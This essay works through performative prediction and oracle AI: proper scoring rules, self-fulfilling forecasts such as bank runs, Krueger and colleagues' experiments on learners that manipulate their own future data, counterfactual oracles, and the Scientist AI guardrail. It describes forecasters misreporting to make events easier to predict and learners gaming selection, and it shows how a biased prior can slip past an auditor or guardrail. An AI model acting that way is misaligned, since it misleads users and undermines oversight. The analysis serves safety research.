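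Carr's preference also has support from a more ordinary kind of belief, people's credences about their own credences. Being certain and right about what your credence is will always be more accurate than being unsure. Anyone who had to choose beliefs for the accuracy that results from holding them would therefore need to be completely certain about the contents of their own mind. Carr rejects this requirement because we can get evidence that our introspection is unreliable.

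The handstand example also shows a gap in Konek and Levinstein's account. They discuss a similar case, in which Bob's chance of leaping across a chasm equals his credence that he will make it, and they count him as rational whatever that credence is. They judge him only by his current state. Someone who should have moved to 0.5 by Bayes' rule but jumped to certainty would also pass, because his new credence matches his new chance. Carr makes this complaint about a related proposal, which scores credences by their distance from the chances. To rule out the jump, Konek and Levinstein would have to evaluate it using the credences he had beforehand.

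Carr thinks the proofs show that Bayes' rule maximizes a certain quantity, but not why anyone should care about that quantity. Until someone gives a reason, she says, these rules are "just so much uninterpreted formalism". The skeptic about the minimization theorem similarly objected that finding an objective the posterior minimizes does not show that anything is pursuing it. On this view, a person who updates by Bayes' rule is following the evidence, and the optimization is a mathematical fact about the result.

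### One false belief for ten true ones

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to deriving what people ought to believe from the value of true beliefs. In ethics, the corresponding strategy can justify harming one person for a larger benefit to others, and critics reply that it ignores the separateness of persons. Berker argues that epistemologists make a similar mistake about propositions. On this view, Emily's accuracy about the ten children cannot compensate for her error about the child in front of her, because her belief about that child should depend on her evidence about that child.

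*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes an appealing view, that people ought to believe what fits their evidence because doing so maximizes their chances of reaching the truth. This explanation works when following the evidence does maximize those chances, but Carr describes an example of Berker's in which it doesn't. A patient will recover from an illness if she believes that she will, but her evidence is that 80% of people with the illness do not recover. Believing that she will recover would give her a true belief, but Carr and Berker both think rationality doesn't require her to believe it.

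The Brier score adds up errors about different propositions, but that alone doesn't cause these trade-offs. If the world stays fixed, each credence affects only its own term in the sum, so Emily can minimize the total by making each one match its own chance. If all ten children were certain to come out, correcting her belief about the visible child would reduce the total from 1 to 0 without making any other belief less accurate. The trade-off depends on the children reading her mind, and Konek and Levinstein's restriction to states removes it.

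Berker's worry still applies, however, to anyone who can't set each credence separately. The network that had to give the same probability of failure every morning was most accurate overall at 0.2, a figure that the evidence doesn't support on any morning, with or without a warning. Maximizing total accuracy therefore conflicted with following the evidence, even though the network's beliefs had no effect on the world.

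## Whether a belief changes what it is about

When the server's operator read "0.429" and moved the load elsewhere, the forecast changed the event it described. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In one of their examples, a bank rates a loan applicant as risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change traffic, and share price forecasts change what traders buy. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to work on economic forecasting from 1928.

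A program that adjusts its beliefs without sharing them changes nothing in the world except its own memory. If it publishes them, fitting beliefs remains separate from steering the world only as long as its objective does not reward the effects of publishing.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Let f(p) be the true probability of an event after someone publishes p as its probability. If publishing has no effect, f(p) is the same for every p. A fixed point is a value of p that is correct once published, meaning f(p) = p. At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, and exactly one exists if a change in p always changes f(p) by at most some fixed fraction, below 1, of that change.

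Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties that coincide when predictions don't affect the data. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that deploying it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when we score each model on the data that model would produce. A probability forecast is stable if it is at a fixed point.

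They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. To add numbers to their example, suppose a forecaster announces a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ, and the announcement makes the true chance 0.7 + 0.2θ. The fixed point is at θ = 0.25, where the announced probability and the true chance are both 0.75 and the expected squared error is 0.188. At θ = 0.333, the forecaster announces 0.833 and the true chance is only 0.767, but the expected squared error falls to 0.183. The error falls because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which outweighs the announcement's loss of accuracy.

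### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. If the published figure is below 0.5, they stay fairly calm and the chance of a run is 0.4. If it is 0.5 or more, many of them queue to get out first, and the chance is 0.95. The newspaper scores its forecaster by log-loss, another name for the logarithmic penalty:

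| Published probability | True chance of a run | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.696 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.531 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.240 |

Both 0.4 and 0.95 are fixed points, so either forecast is accurate once published. But a run with a chance of 0.95 is much easier to predict than one with a chance of 0.4. Even the badly mistaken forecast of 0.6 scores better than the accurate forecast of 0.4.

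Suppose the newspaper tries two forecasters, each on 100 banks of this kind. The first always publishes 0.4, sees about 40 runs and has a total loss of about 67. The second always publishes 0.95, sees about 95 runs and has a total loss of about 20. An editor who keeps the forecaster with the lower loss will keep the second, whose forecasts led to about 55 more runs. The editor does the selecting, so neither forecaster needs to want anything.

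Checking the forecasts against events would not reveal the problem either, because events to which the second forecaster assigns 0.95 happen 95% of the time. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, note that people distrust self-fulfilling prophecies even though true predictions are hard to fault. They defend this distrust and argue that automated prediction makes the problems worse.

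Beliefs about this morning's server warning can't raise the ELBO by changing the data, because the data are already in. But the bank forecaster's score depends on an event that comes after the forecast and is partly caused by it, so the forecaster may be tempted to choose a forecast for its effect on the event. Emily, in the garden of mind-reading children, faced the same temptation.

### What proper scoring rules reward

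Log-loss and squared error are proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. The proof of this assumes that the report doesn't change the event's probability. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine how much of the result holds when the report does change it. They were thinking of oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that only answers questions.

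In their bank-run example, the chance of a run depends smoothly on the forecast, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecaster minimizes her expected squared error by announcing that a run is certain. This makes the outcome more predictable but overstates the chance of a run, which is then 0.946. Her expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 at the fixed points of 0.1 and 0.9.

One might hope that honesty would return if there were only one fixed point to choose. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.6 plus some fraction of the difference between the published figure and 0.6. That fraction, the slope, measures how strongly depositors respond. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the expected squared error is always 0.240. The forecaster can usually do better:

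| Slope | Best report | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.080 |

A short calculation explains the pattern. Setting the slope of the expected error to zero gives, for any best report strictly between 0 and 1,

report − true chance = slope × (report − 0.5)

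So the best report is accurate only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the report is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for every strictly proper scoring rule and every point strictly between 0 and 1, some response has that point as its only fixed point, yet a different report scores better. They also show that for a randomly drawn smooth response, under mild conditions, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

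The error has a limit that grows with the forecaster's influence and depends on the scoring rule. For two outcomes, an engineer can make this limit as small as desired by choosing a rule whose stakes rise exponentially with the reported probability. But to keep the error below 0.01 when the slope may reach 0.5, such a rule must penalize a small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. A network trained on it might learn very little about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule achieving this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do so.

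When there are several fixed points, the exponential rules also leave the forecaster with a preference for either the highest or the lowest, depending on how the engineer builds them. In the smooth bank run, the engineer would in effect choose between a chance of 0.9 and a chance of 0.1 by choosing a scoring rule.

To see how large the errors might be, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear responses over five outcomes and calculated the best report for each under a squared-error rule, dropping 52 cases that took too long. The straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.100 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These are toy responses, and nobody knows how strongly real audiences would react to an AI system's forecasts, but the results suggest that a forecaster can improve its score by misreporting even without unusual circumstances.

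### Taking the world as given

The incentive disappears if the forecaster compares candidate reports while holding the true probability fixed. To do this, she publishes a probability, observes the resulting frequency, publishes the probability that would have been best for that frequency, and repeats. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend such procedures because they lead toward fixed points without choosing among them to improve the score. Konek and Levinstein's advice to Emily, to judge a belief against the chances as they are, has the same structure.

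In the first bank example, a forecaster who starts at 0.3 settles at 0.4, while one who starts at 0.6 settles at 0.95. Neither is aiming at calm or panic, but the second forecaster's bank still suffers a run. Removing the incentive therefore makes the outcome depend on where the process started, and that outcome can still be bad.

Retraining may never settle. Suppose the government guarantees deposits whenever the published chance of a bank run reaches 0.5, and the actual chance is 0.1 with the guarantee and 0.6 without it. No fixed point exists, so a forecaster who keeps matching the last frequency alternates between 0.6 and 0.1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss curves upward steadily and the data respond mildly enough to the model, and that it can fail to converge when a condition is not met.

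*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. It offers a guarantee for algorithms with low regret, which do nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the guarantee holds however predictions affect the data. Under the government's policy, a forecaster who published 0.49 four times in five and 0.51 otherwise would see runs half the time, and no constant forecast would have done much better. But the true chance of a run would be 0.6 after every 0.49 and 0.1 after every 0.51, so every individual forecast would be wrong.

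Researchers have extended this work to models that produce text and images. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes a proof that retraining a generative model partly on its own output converges if that output makes up a small enough share of the data. For language models, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* reports retraining results that resemble the earlier stability theorems. These results concern where retraining settles, not whether a model learns to influence events to improve its score.

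### Learners that changed their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used very small learners to test whether a learner with a short-sighted loss would exploit its influence on future data if some other process selected it for performance. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and revealed if the learner tends to learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

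In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance on the next step and can be predicted perfectly. Predicting more than 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error. Ordinary gradient descent reduces only the current error, so it doesn't train the learner to accept that increase for a smaller error on the next step.

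The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning settings. It trains many learners side by side and, after each interval, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best-performing 20% and randomly adjusts their settings. The loss and the gradient descent within each learner stayed the same. Learners almost never used the trick without this outer selection but often did with it, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent.

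A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. Learners without outer selection did, but learners under population-based training often cooperated.

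Cooperation in this game is evidence that learners were investing in their own future data, which their objective did not reward. They cooperated even when selection followed every step. The researchers suggest that a learner cooperating now was probably also cooperating just before, so it is receiving the benefit when selection takes place. To check this, they replaced population-based training with an outer learner that lacked this feature. It produced cooperation only when it could take more than one step into account.

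More surprisingly, one algorithm failed even without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. Because the learner usually repeated its last action, it mostly saw cooperation rewarded after cooperation and defection punished after defection. This correlation between its successive actions led it to wrongly value cooperation over defection. Avoiding selection for consequences is therefore not enough if the learner's data depend on what it has just done.

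The researchers also simulated a more realistic setting, a news recommender that predicts which articles users will click. Showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see tend to leave. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selects recommenders for accuracy, and 20 without it. Population-based training improved the predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At accuracy below 60%, it caused less change than ordinary training, so only fairly capable recommenders responded to the incentive.

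The researchers also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits another. It reduced the unwanted behavior to near its usual level in the two simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one configuration with ten learners. It did not work well in the recommender.

The researchers built these environments to reward influence, and some of the learners had only one adjustable number, so the experiments don't show how often large models would find such incentives in practice. They do show that an engineer can't determine a system's incentives from its loss function alone. The vendor who kept the forecasting network whose customers had the fewest failures was doing the outer loop's selection by hand.

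### Scoring answers that nobody reads

The oldest detailed remedy is to score a system only on answers that had no chance to influence anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed such a system, called a counterfactual oracle, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They made the worst-case assumption that the system is a reward-maximizer clever enough to manipulate anyone who reads its answers.

Each time someone asks a question, a random device decides whether to erase the answer. Usually it doesn't, and the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally it does, and an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the event and scores the prediction. If E is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

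reward = E × score(outcome, answer)

The oracle's answer can affect the outcome only when the reward is zero, so the oracle does best by reporting what it would expect if nobody read the answer. In the first bank example, if the chance of a run is 0.4 when nobody reads the answer, the oracle answers 0.4 and has no reason to say 0.95.

This safety reduces accuracy, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows. They trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was published, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, since 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased questions but not on published ones. The fixed point for that company is 10.5, but training does not push the network toward it.

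The gap can also do harm. Suppose the depositors are already nervous, and the chance of a run is 0.55 if no figure is published. Publishing a figure below 0.5 would still calm them and lower the chance to 0.4. The oracle answers 0.55, the newspaper prints it, and the chance rises to 0.95. Training did not reward the oracle for causing this rise, but its answer was the chance of a run if nobody printed the figure.

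Training the oracle this way also has practical problems. It learns only from questions whose answers are erased, so if erasures happen 1% of the time, 500 training examples require 50,000 questions. The automatic scorer must be able to find out the truth and resist manipulation. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone gives the treatment after an erasure. And if people respond to an erased answer by asking a second oracle, the first will predict a world that the second one influences.

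Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. That could prevent a long manipulative message, but it wouldn't help the bank, because a forecaster limited to 0.4 and 0.95 could still choose the forecast that causes the run. They warn against asking such an oracle questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

For some questions, however, people want a forecast of what would happen if no one read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good warning about a future risk should prevent what it predicts. An operator who asks whether a server will fail if she does nothing gets a useful answer even though reading it leads her to act. The paper also moves the erasures into the oracle's internal model, so no real answer has to be thrown away.

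*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another way to remove the incentive, which is to score several predictors against each other so that one's gain is another's loss. Causing the bank run would then give a predictor no advantage over its competitors, because the run would become easier for all of them to predict. The method needs more than one predictor, and the paper concentrates on forecasts that people use to choose between actions.

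### Fixed data and published predictions as interventions

A simpler way to remove the incentive is to train the network on records that were complete before training began, since its answers cannot change them. The Scientist AI design does this. It also requires consequence-invariance, which rules out the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues built.

Fixed data don't include the effects of a network's own answers, though. A network that has never published a forecast might learn the chance of a bank run from banks that nobody made forecasts about, and repeat the counterfactual oracle's error of 0.4 with the nervous depositors. If engineers then add the results to the next dataset, the network's successor learns that such banks usually fail and predicts 0.95. Each network was trained on fixed data, but training one after another is the same repeated retraining as before, and it has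 settled on the outcome in which depositors run on the bank.

Bengio and colleagues deal with this by making the published prediction a variable in the Predictor's model of the world. The Predictor must answer questions of the form "what is the probability of a run if the system publishes q?" They write this as an intervention, using the notation of causal modeling:

Q(run | context, do(published prediction = q))

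The "do" means that someone sets the published value from outside, so the value is not evidence about anything that came before it. A forecaster's choice of 0.95 would normally suggest that the bank was already weak, but a 0.95 set by intervention changes only what we should expect to happen afterward. For the first bank, the Predictor would answer 0.4 for any q below 0.5 and 0.95 for any q of 0.5 or above. Each q has one correct answer, so the Predictor has no choice between the fixed points.

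Under the second part of the rule, training may simulate what happens after a prediction is published and use the simulation to update the Predictor, but no learning signal may pass back through the published value. Otherwise, gradient descent could adjust the prediction to make the simulated outcome easier to predict, which would bring back the incentive inside the simulation.

The scaffold then decides what to publish. It looks for a value that satisfies

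q = Q(run | context, do(published prediction = q))

which is the fixed-point condition. If it finds several, it chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit. If it finds none, as with the government guarantee, it can publish the value with the smallest mismatch. That would be a figure just under 0.5, when the true chance is 0.6. It can also decline to publish, and the guardrail can force it to. If silence leaves the chance of a run at 0.4, publishing 0.95 would raise the log-odds by 3.35, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it.

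Choosing between 0.4 and 0.95 means choosing how likely the run is, so a scaffold that picks 0.4 because depositors will then keep their savings is an agent by the definition used here. Bengio and colleagues accept agency there, but the protection depends on the rule the scaffold follows. If a programmer told it to publish whichever fixed point had the lowest expected log-loss, it would publish 0.95 and cause the run, as the forecaster did, even though the Predictor supplying the numbers was disinterested.

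The Predictor also has to get the interventional answers right, which is hard to do from past records. Most published forecasts above 0.5 will have concerned banks that were already in trouble, so a simple summary of the records can't separate the effect of the forecast from the weakness of the bank. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small, harmless cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the data. Whether what the Predictor learns from harmless cases would also apply to a bank panic would have to be tested.

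### The charge of inaccuracy

Critics of disinterested predictors argue that a system that ignores its own influence must be less accurate. For example, Krueger and colleagues recall a model that predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma because doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively. If a hospital relaxed their care because of the prediction, the prediction would become false.

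*Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats blindness to consequences as the safest property an oracle could have, but says it is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to train for it reliably. This blindness also extends to non-causal influence. An oracle without it might treat its own prediction as evidence about other parts of the world and choose the prediction that goes with an easier outcome.

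The Scientist AI's Predictor forecasts what publishing each answer would do, so it is not blind in the critics' sense. Bengio and colleagues can therefore agree that ignoring influence reduces accuracy and say that their design takes it into account. In the nervous bank example, the scaffold could find and publish 0.4, which the counterfactual oracle would miss.

But "accurate" has two meanings here, which illustrates the general point in *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* that performativity makes accurate prediction ambiguous. It can mean that the published probability matches the true one, in which case 0.4 and 0.95 are equally good, and a predictor that understands its influence loses no accuracy by leaving the choice to someone else. It can also mean that the prediction scores well on what happens. By that measure 0.4 is much worse, with a log-loss of 0.673 against 0.199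 for 0.95, and the predictor can get the better score only by causing the run.

A disinterested predictor must accept that loss, which creates a problem when forecasting services compete. The training rule binds the company that builds the Predictor, but a newspaper choosing between services may see only their past scores. If it buys the service with the best record, it selects predictors in the way the training rule forbids. To avoid this, buyers would have to compare forecasts of events that the forecasts couldn't affect.

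## Whether anything besides evidence enters the objective

Engineers can build a preference into a program's beliefs even if they train it on fixed records and keep its answers private so that they change nothing. They may add the preference openly as a term in the objective, but it may also be in the prior, where it is hard to tell from an honest judgment. Even choices that engineers make only to save computation can bias an answer.

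### Counting one class twice

Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the difference with two classifiers, programs that assign probabilities to categories. They argue that the first, which learns from log-likelihood alone, has no goal because its objective is "a natural consequence of making observations". They say the second, in which the engineer has doubled the weight on one category, does have a preference.

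Suppose the operator has records of 700 mornings with a warning, and the server failed on 300 of the nights that followed. To fit these records, the first classifier chooses the q that maximizes

300 ln q + 400 ln(1 − q)

which is 300/700, or 0.429. Doubling the weight on failures turns the 300 into 600, and the best q becomes 600/1,000, or 0.6. The second classifier gives the answer it would give if every failure in the records had happened twice.

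It is less clear what this classifier prefers. Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness as a preference about the environment, but the weighted score depends only on the records, so a failure tonight would not improve it. The weight expresses a preference between mistakes, because it penalizes understating the danger more than overstating it. An operator might want that if an unexpected failure costs her twice as much as a needless precaution. She should then take precautions whenever the probability of failure is above one third, which is exactly when the weighted figure is above one half. But reading a weighted figure of 0.6 as the probability of failure would overstate the danger.

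Doubling the weight can also remove a bias. If the logging software had stored only every second failure to save space, the file would contain 150 failures and 400 quiet nights. The unweighted answer would be 0.273, and doubling the weight on failures would restore 0.429. An inspector who finds the doubled weight therefore needs to know how the vendor collected the records to tell whether it adds a bias or removes one.

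### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

A more direct way to add a preference is to reward the program for believing something agreeable. Let u(h) be a number for how much somebody likes hypothesis h, and add its average to the ELBO:

ELBO(q) + average under q of u(h)

Apart from a constant, this is KL-regularized reward maximization with the posterior as its reference, u as its reward and β at 1. The best belief is therefore

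tilted(h) = posterior(h) × exp(u(h)) / C

where C makes the probabilities add up to one.

Let u be −1 if the server fails and 0 if it survives. Multiplying the posterior probability of failure by exp(−1), which is 0.368, gives 0.1577, and the probability of survival stays at 0.5714. The program then reports

0.1577 / (0.1577 + 0.5714) = 0.216

One unit of dislike halved the probability assigned to failure. In odds, it cancels about nine tenths of the effect of one warning. Even a weak dislike has some effect, because the ELBO is flat at its maximum and adding a term with any slope there moves the optimum. A dislike of 0.1 lowers the probability from 0.429 to 0.404.

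Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) presents an economic model of people who believe things partly because the beliefs are pleasant. These people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism makes them happier now. It also distorts their decisions, because someone who is too optimistic about becoming rich will save too little. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people's beliefs balance these two effects to give them the highest average well-being over their lives.

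They find that a small optimistic bias typically brings a first-order gain and only a second-order cost. To see what this means, suppose the operator loses 0.2 units of well-being from worry for each unit of probability she gives to a failure, and that acting on a mistaken belief costs her the square of the error:

| Believed probability of failure | Gain from less worry | Cost of worse decisions | Net |
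|---|---|---|---|
| 0.429 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.419 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |
| 0.329 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.229 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |

A slightly wrong belief does almost no harm, because it leads to almost the same decisions as the true one. She does best at 0.329. Brunnermeier and Parker use the same reasoning to explain why investors overestimate their returns and like assets with a small chance of a very large gain.

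A preference about what to believe is different from a goal about the world, and the two can conflict. The program with the tilted ELBO reports 0.216, which may reassure the operator so that she leaves the server alone. An agent that wanted to prevent the failure would exaggerate the danger instead. The program's objective penalizes belief in a failure but doesn't reward preventing one. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, by contrast, whether a belief is optimal depends partly on its effects on later decisions. Beliefs in that model are closer to actions, since a pleasant belief that led to ruin would still score badly.

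### The same answer from another prior

The figure of 0.216 is also an exact Bayesian posterior. An operator who had started with a prior of 0.084 instead of 0.2, and who then saw the warning, would calculate

(0.084 × 0.9) / (0.084 × 0.9 + 0.916 × 0.3) = 0.216

This follows because the posterior is proportional to prior × likelihood, so multiplying the posterior by exp(u) gives the same result as multiplying the prior by exp(u) before the data arrive. For the classifier with the doubled weight, the equivalent prior is one third.

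The two explanations also give the same result on every other morning. If there had been no warning, the dislike of failure and the lower prior would both have led to 0.013. An inspector could ask about any combination of evidence without learning whether the program dislikes failures or started out thinking them rare. The preference works the same way in Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Investors come to hold different prior beliefs because of how those beliefs affect their well-being, so examining how they respond to news would not reveal the bias.

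A preference that the program applies at each update does have a detectable effect. After two warnings the program would report 0.233, whereas the prior of 0.084 would lead to 0.453. But somebody would also arrive at 0.233 if they thought each warning was only 1.1 times as likely before a failure as before a quiet night.

Comparing the reports with events helps more. Over many mornings when the program reported 0.216, the server would fail about 43% of the time, and the operator would know something was wrong. She still wouldn't know why, since an engineer who had come from a company with more reliable servers might have chosen 0.084 in good faith. An event that has never happened, such as a new kind of accident, has no record to compare the reports with.

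### Checking where the prior came from

The natural reply is to examine the choice of prior instead of the output. Bengio and colleagues make this one of the four ingredients of their safety argument, which requires that the prior and the dataset serve only as inputs to forming a belief. They have in mind a broad prior that favors short theories, regardless of what those theories imply for anyone's plans. They concede that consequence-invariance secures neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior", so the prior needs its own check.

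If servers A and B are identical, one unit of dislike for tonight's surge hitting A lowers the probability the machine assigns to that outcome from 0.5 to 0.269. Swapping A and B reveals the preference if it is a term in the objective, but not if an engineer writes 0.269 into the prior, because the prior then already treats the two servers differently.

Checking the prior's origin works well for the single server. The operator can point to 1,000 past nights with 200 failures, and an engineer who proposed 0.084 would have to explain where it came from. Priors over scientific theories are harder to check because there is no record of how often theories of a given kind turn out to be true. A prior based on length provides a rule for assigning probabilities, but a theory's length depends on the language used to write it. One unit of dislike has the same effect as making a theory 1.44 bits longer,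 and a typed character usually takes eight bits. Two engineers with no preferences could easily choose languages in which the same theory's length differs by more than the bias an inspector is looking for.

Differences of this size can matter for safety. The guardrail blocks an action if it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by 1 or more. Suppose the script outputs a proposal to cut off all users. On one theory this raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.09, and on another it has no effect. If the theories are equally probable, the average is 0.05, the log-odds rise by 1.65, and the guardrail blocks the action. Now suppose an engineer finds the first theory unwelcome and lowers its prior log-odds by two units (2.9 bits). The average falls to 0.020 and the rise to 0.68, so the guardrail allows the action. The symmetry condition can't detect this, because relabeling leaves causal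 laws unchanged.

A general penalty on predicting the harm would distort the guardrail less, because it would lower the harm's log-odds equally with and without the action, and the guardrail uses only the difference between the two.

Bengio and colleagues think it would be difficult to select data that made the posterior steer events, and very unlikely that this would happen by accident. They also argue that if the posterior came to favor a theory involving a hidden malicious agent, people could find out by asking the Predictor for its explanations. Such a posterior would assign a higher probability to harm, so the guardrail would become more cautious. This argument works for priors that exaggerate danger, but a wishful prior makes the guardrail less cautious, and the theory it underweights would be less likely to appear among the explanations.

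An auditor could ask who set the prior, and whether they did so before knowing which questions users would ask. The auditor could also repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors. After one warning, priors of 0.1 and 0.3 give posteriors of 0.25 and 0.563, so the choice matters a great deal. After five independent warnings, they give 0.964 and 0.990, and few decisions would depend on the difference. I think the reply succeeds where evidence is plentiful or the prior has a traceable source. Otherwise, we have to trust the people who built the system that only evidence shaped the answer.

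### Choosing the loss, the divergence and the family

Some statisticians depart from Bayes' rule deliberately in order to get better beliefs. In generalized variational inference, Knoblauch and colleagues let the engineer choose each part of the objective. The program finds the q, within a chosen family, that minimizes

average under q of the total loss on the data + D(q||prior)

The loss measures how badly a hypothesis fits each observation, and D is any suitable divergence. Ordinary variational inference uses the negative log-likelihood as the loss and the KL divergence as D. Each choice relaxes one assumption behind the standard posterior. A different loss helps when the likelihood is wrong, a different divergence helps when the prior is poor, and a restricted family helps when computing power is limited.

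The loss determines what the belief is about. Suppose a server was down for 2, 3, 3, 4 and 58 minutes on five nights, and an engineer wants to estimate the downtime on a typical night. With a flat prior, a squared-error loss centers the belief on the mean, 14 minutes, while a loss equal to the distance between the estimate and each observation centers it on the median, 3 minutes. The mean suits an engineer who wants to budget for total downtime, and the median suits one who wants to know what tomorrow will probably be like. The engineer's purpose therefore enters the objective by determining which quantity is estimated, but it doesn't favor any particular value for that quantity.

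Other adjustments express a judgment about the evidence. An operator who only half trusts the monitoring software could halve the loss for its warning, which moves the probability of failure after a warning from 0.429 to 0.302. Doubling the weight on the KL divergence from the prior has the same effect, so this change, too, can be read as either distrust of the software or attachment to the earlier belief.

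Knoblauch and colleagues prove that with the KL divergence and no restriction on the family, any loss leads to a belief proportional to prior × exp(−total loss), provided that this product has a finite total over all hypotheses. The theorem doesn't require the loss to measure evidence. If an engineer subtracts u(h) from the usual loss, the result is the tilted belief, and 0.216 becomes a legitimate generalized posterior. Knoblauch and colleagues designed the framework for models that fit reality badly, and they report that it improves predictions from Bayesian neural networks. But because the framework allows so many losses, an auditor who knows only that a system's output is a generalized posterior knows very little about what went into it.

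### An approximation that takes sides

A restricted family can produce a one-sided answer even when nobody has a preference and the prior is balanced. Suppose a machine has two disks from the same batch. Each is as likely to be faulty as sound, and they are in the same condition with probability 0.9. The exact posterior p therefore assigns probability 0.45 to both being faulty, 0.45 to both being sound, and 0.05 to each mixed case.

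A program that must treat the disks as independent can store only a probability for each. These are its divergences from p in both orders:

| Probability that each disk is faulty | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.498 | 0.656 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.75 | 0.498 | 0.656 |

Minimizing KL(p||q) gives 0.5, the correct probability for each disk. Ordinary variational inference minimizes KL(q||p), which gives either 0.25 for both disks or 0.75 for both. KL(q||p) heavily penalizes q for putting probability where p has little. With 0.5 for each disk, q gives the mixed cases a total of 0.5, although their true probability is 0.1. Using 0.75 for both disks reduces that total to 0.375, and this outweighs the added penalty for giving too little probability to the case where both are sound. KL(p||q) penalizes that error more, because q would give only 0.063 to a case with a true probability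 of 0.45.

If the disks agreed with a probability of less than about 0.881, KL(q||p) would also give 0.5. Above that probability there are two best answers, and the starting value determines which one the program reaches. Coordinate ascent reaches 0.75 if it starts from 0.6 and 0.25 if it starts from 0.4. An operator might therefore order new disks after seeing the first result but not the second, even though the evidence is the same.

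Engineers can also choose divergences between and beyond these two. In *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets*, da Silva, da Silva and Mesquita (2024) tested families of divergences with an adjustable number, α. When they trained a GFlowNet to sample from a distribution with several separate peaks, setting α to −2 led it, early in training, to cover all the peaks without separating them. Setting α to 2 led it to concentrate on one region, and 0.5 gave an accurate approximation. They suggest that this flexibility suits both Bayesian inference, where the aim is to match the whole posterior, and combinatorial optimization, where the aim is to find a few high-scoring solutions. Each of these divergences is zero only when the sampler matches its target exactly. The choice between them matters because real training stops short of an exact match.

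### Preference or error

It seems wrong to say that the program that reports 0.75 wants the disks to be faulty, even though it has broken a symmetry between faulty and sound disks, as a system with a goal would. Its objective gives 0.25 and 0.75 the same score, and if the engineer picks the starting value at random, the program will reach each value equally often.

Two experiments could separate this kind of error from a preference. The first is to reverse the coding, so that the program stores the probability that a disk is sound. If the program again starts from 0.6, it will report that each disk is sound with probability 0.75, because the bias came from the starting number, not its meaning. A term in the objective that penalized belief in sound disks would still push the result toward faulty disks after the recoding. The second is to enlarge the family. A program that can represent the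 link between the disks will report 0.5, so the error disappears with more computation. The server's 0.216 came from an unrestricted family, and more computation would only make that figure more precise.

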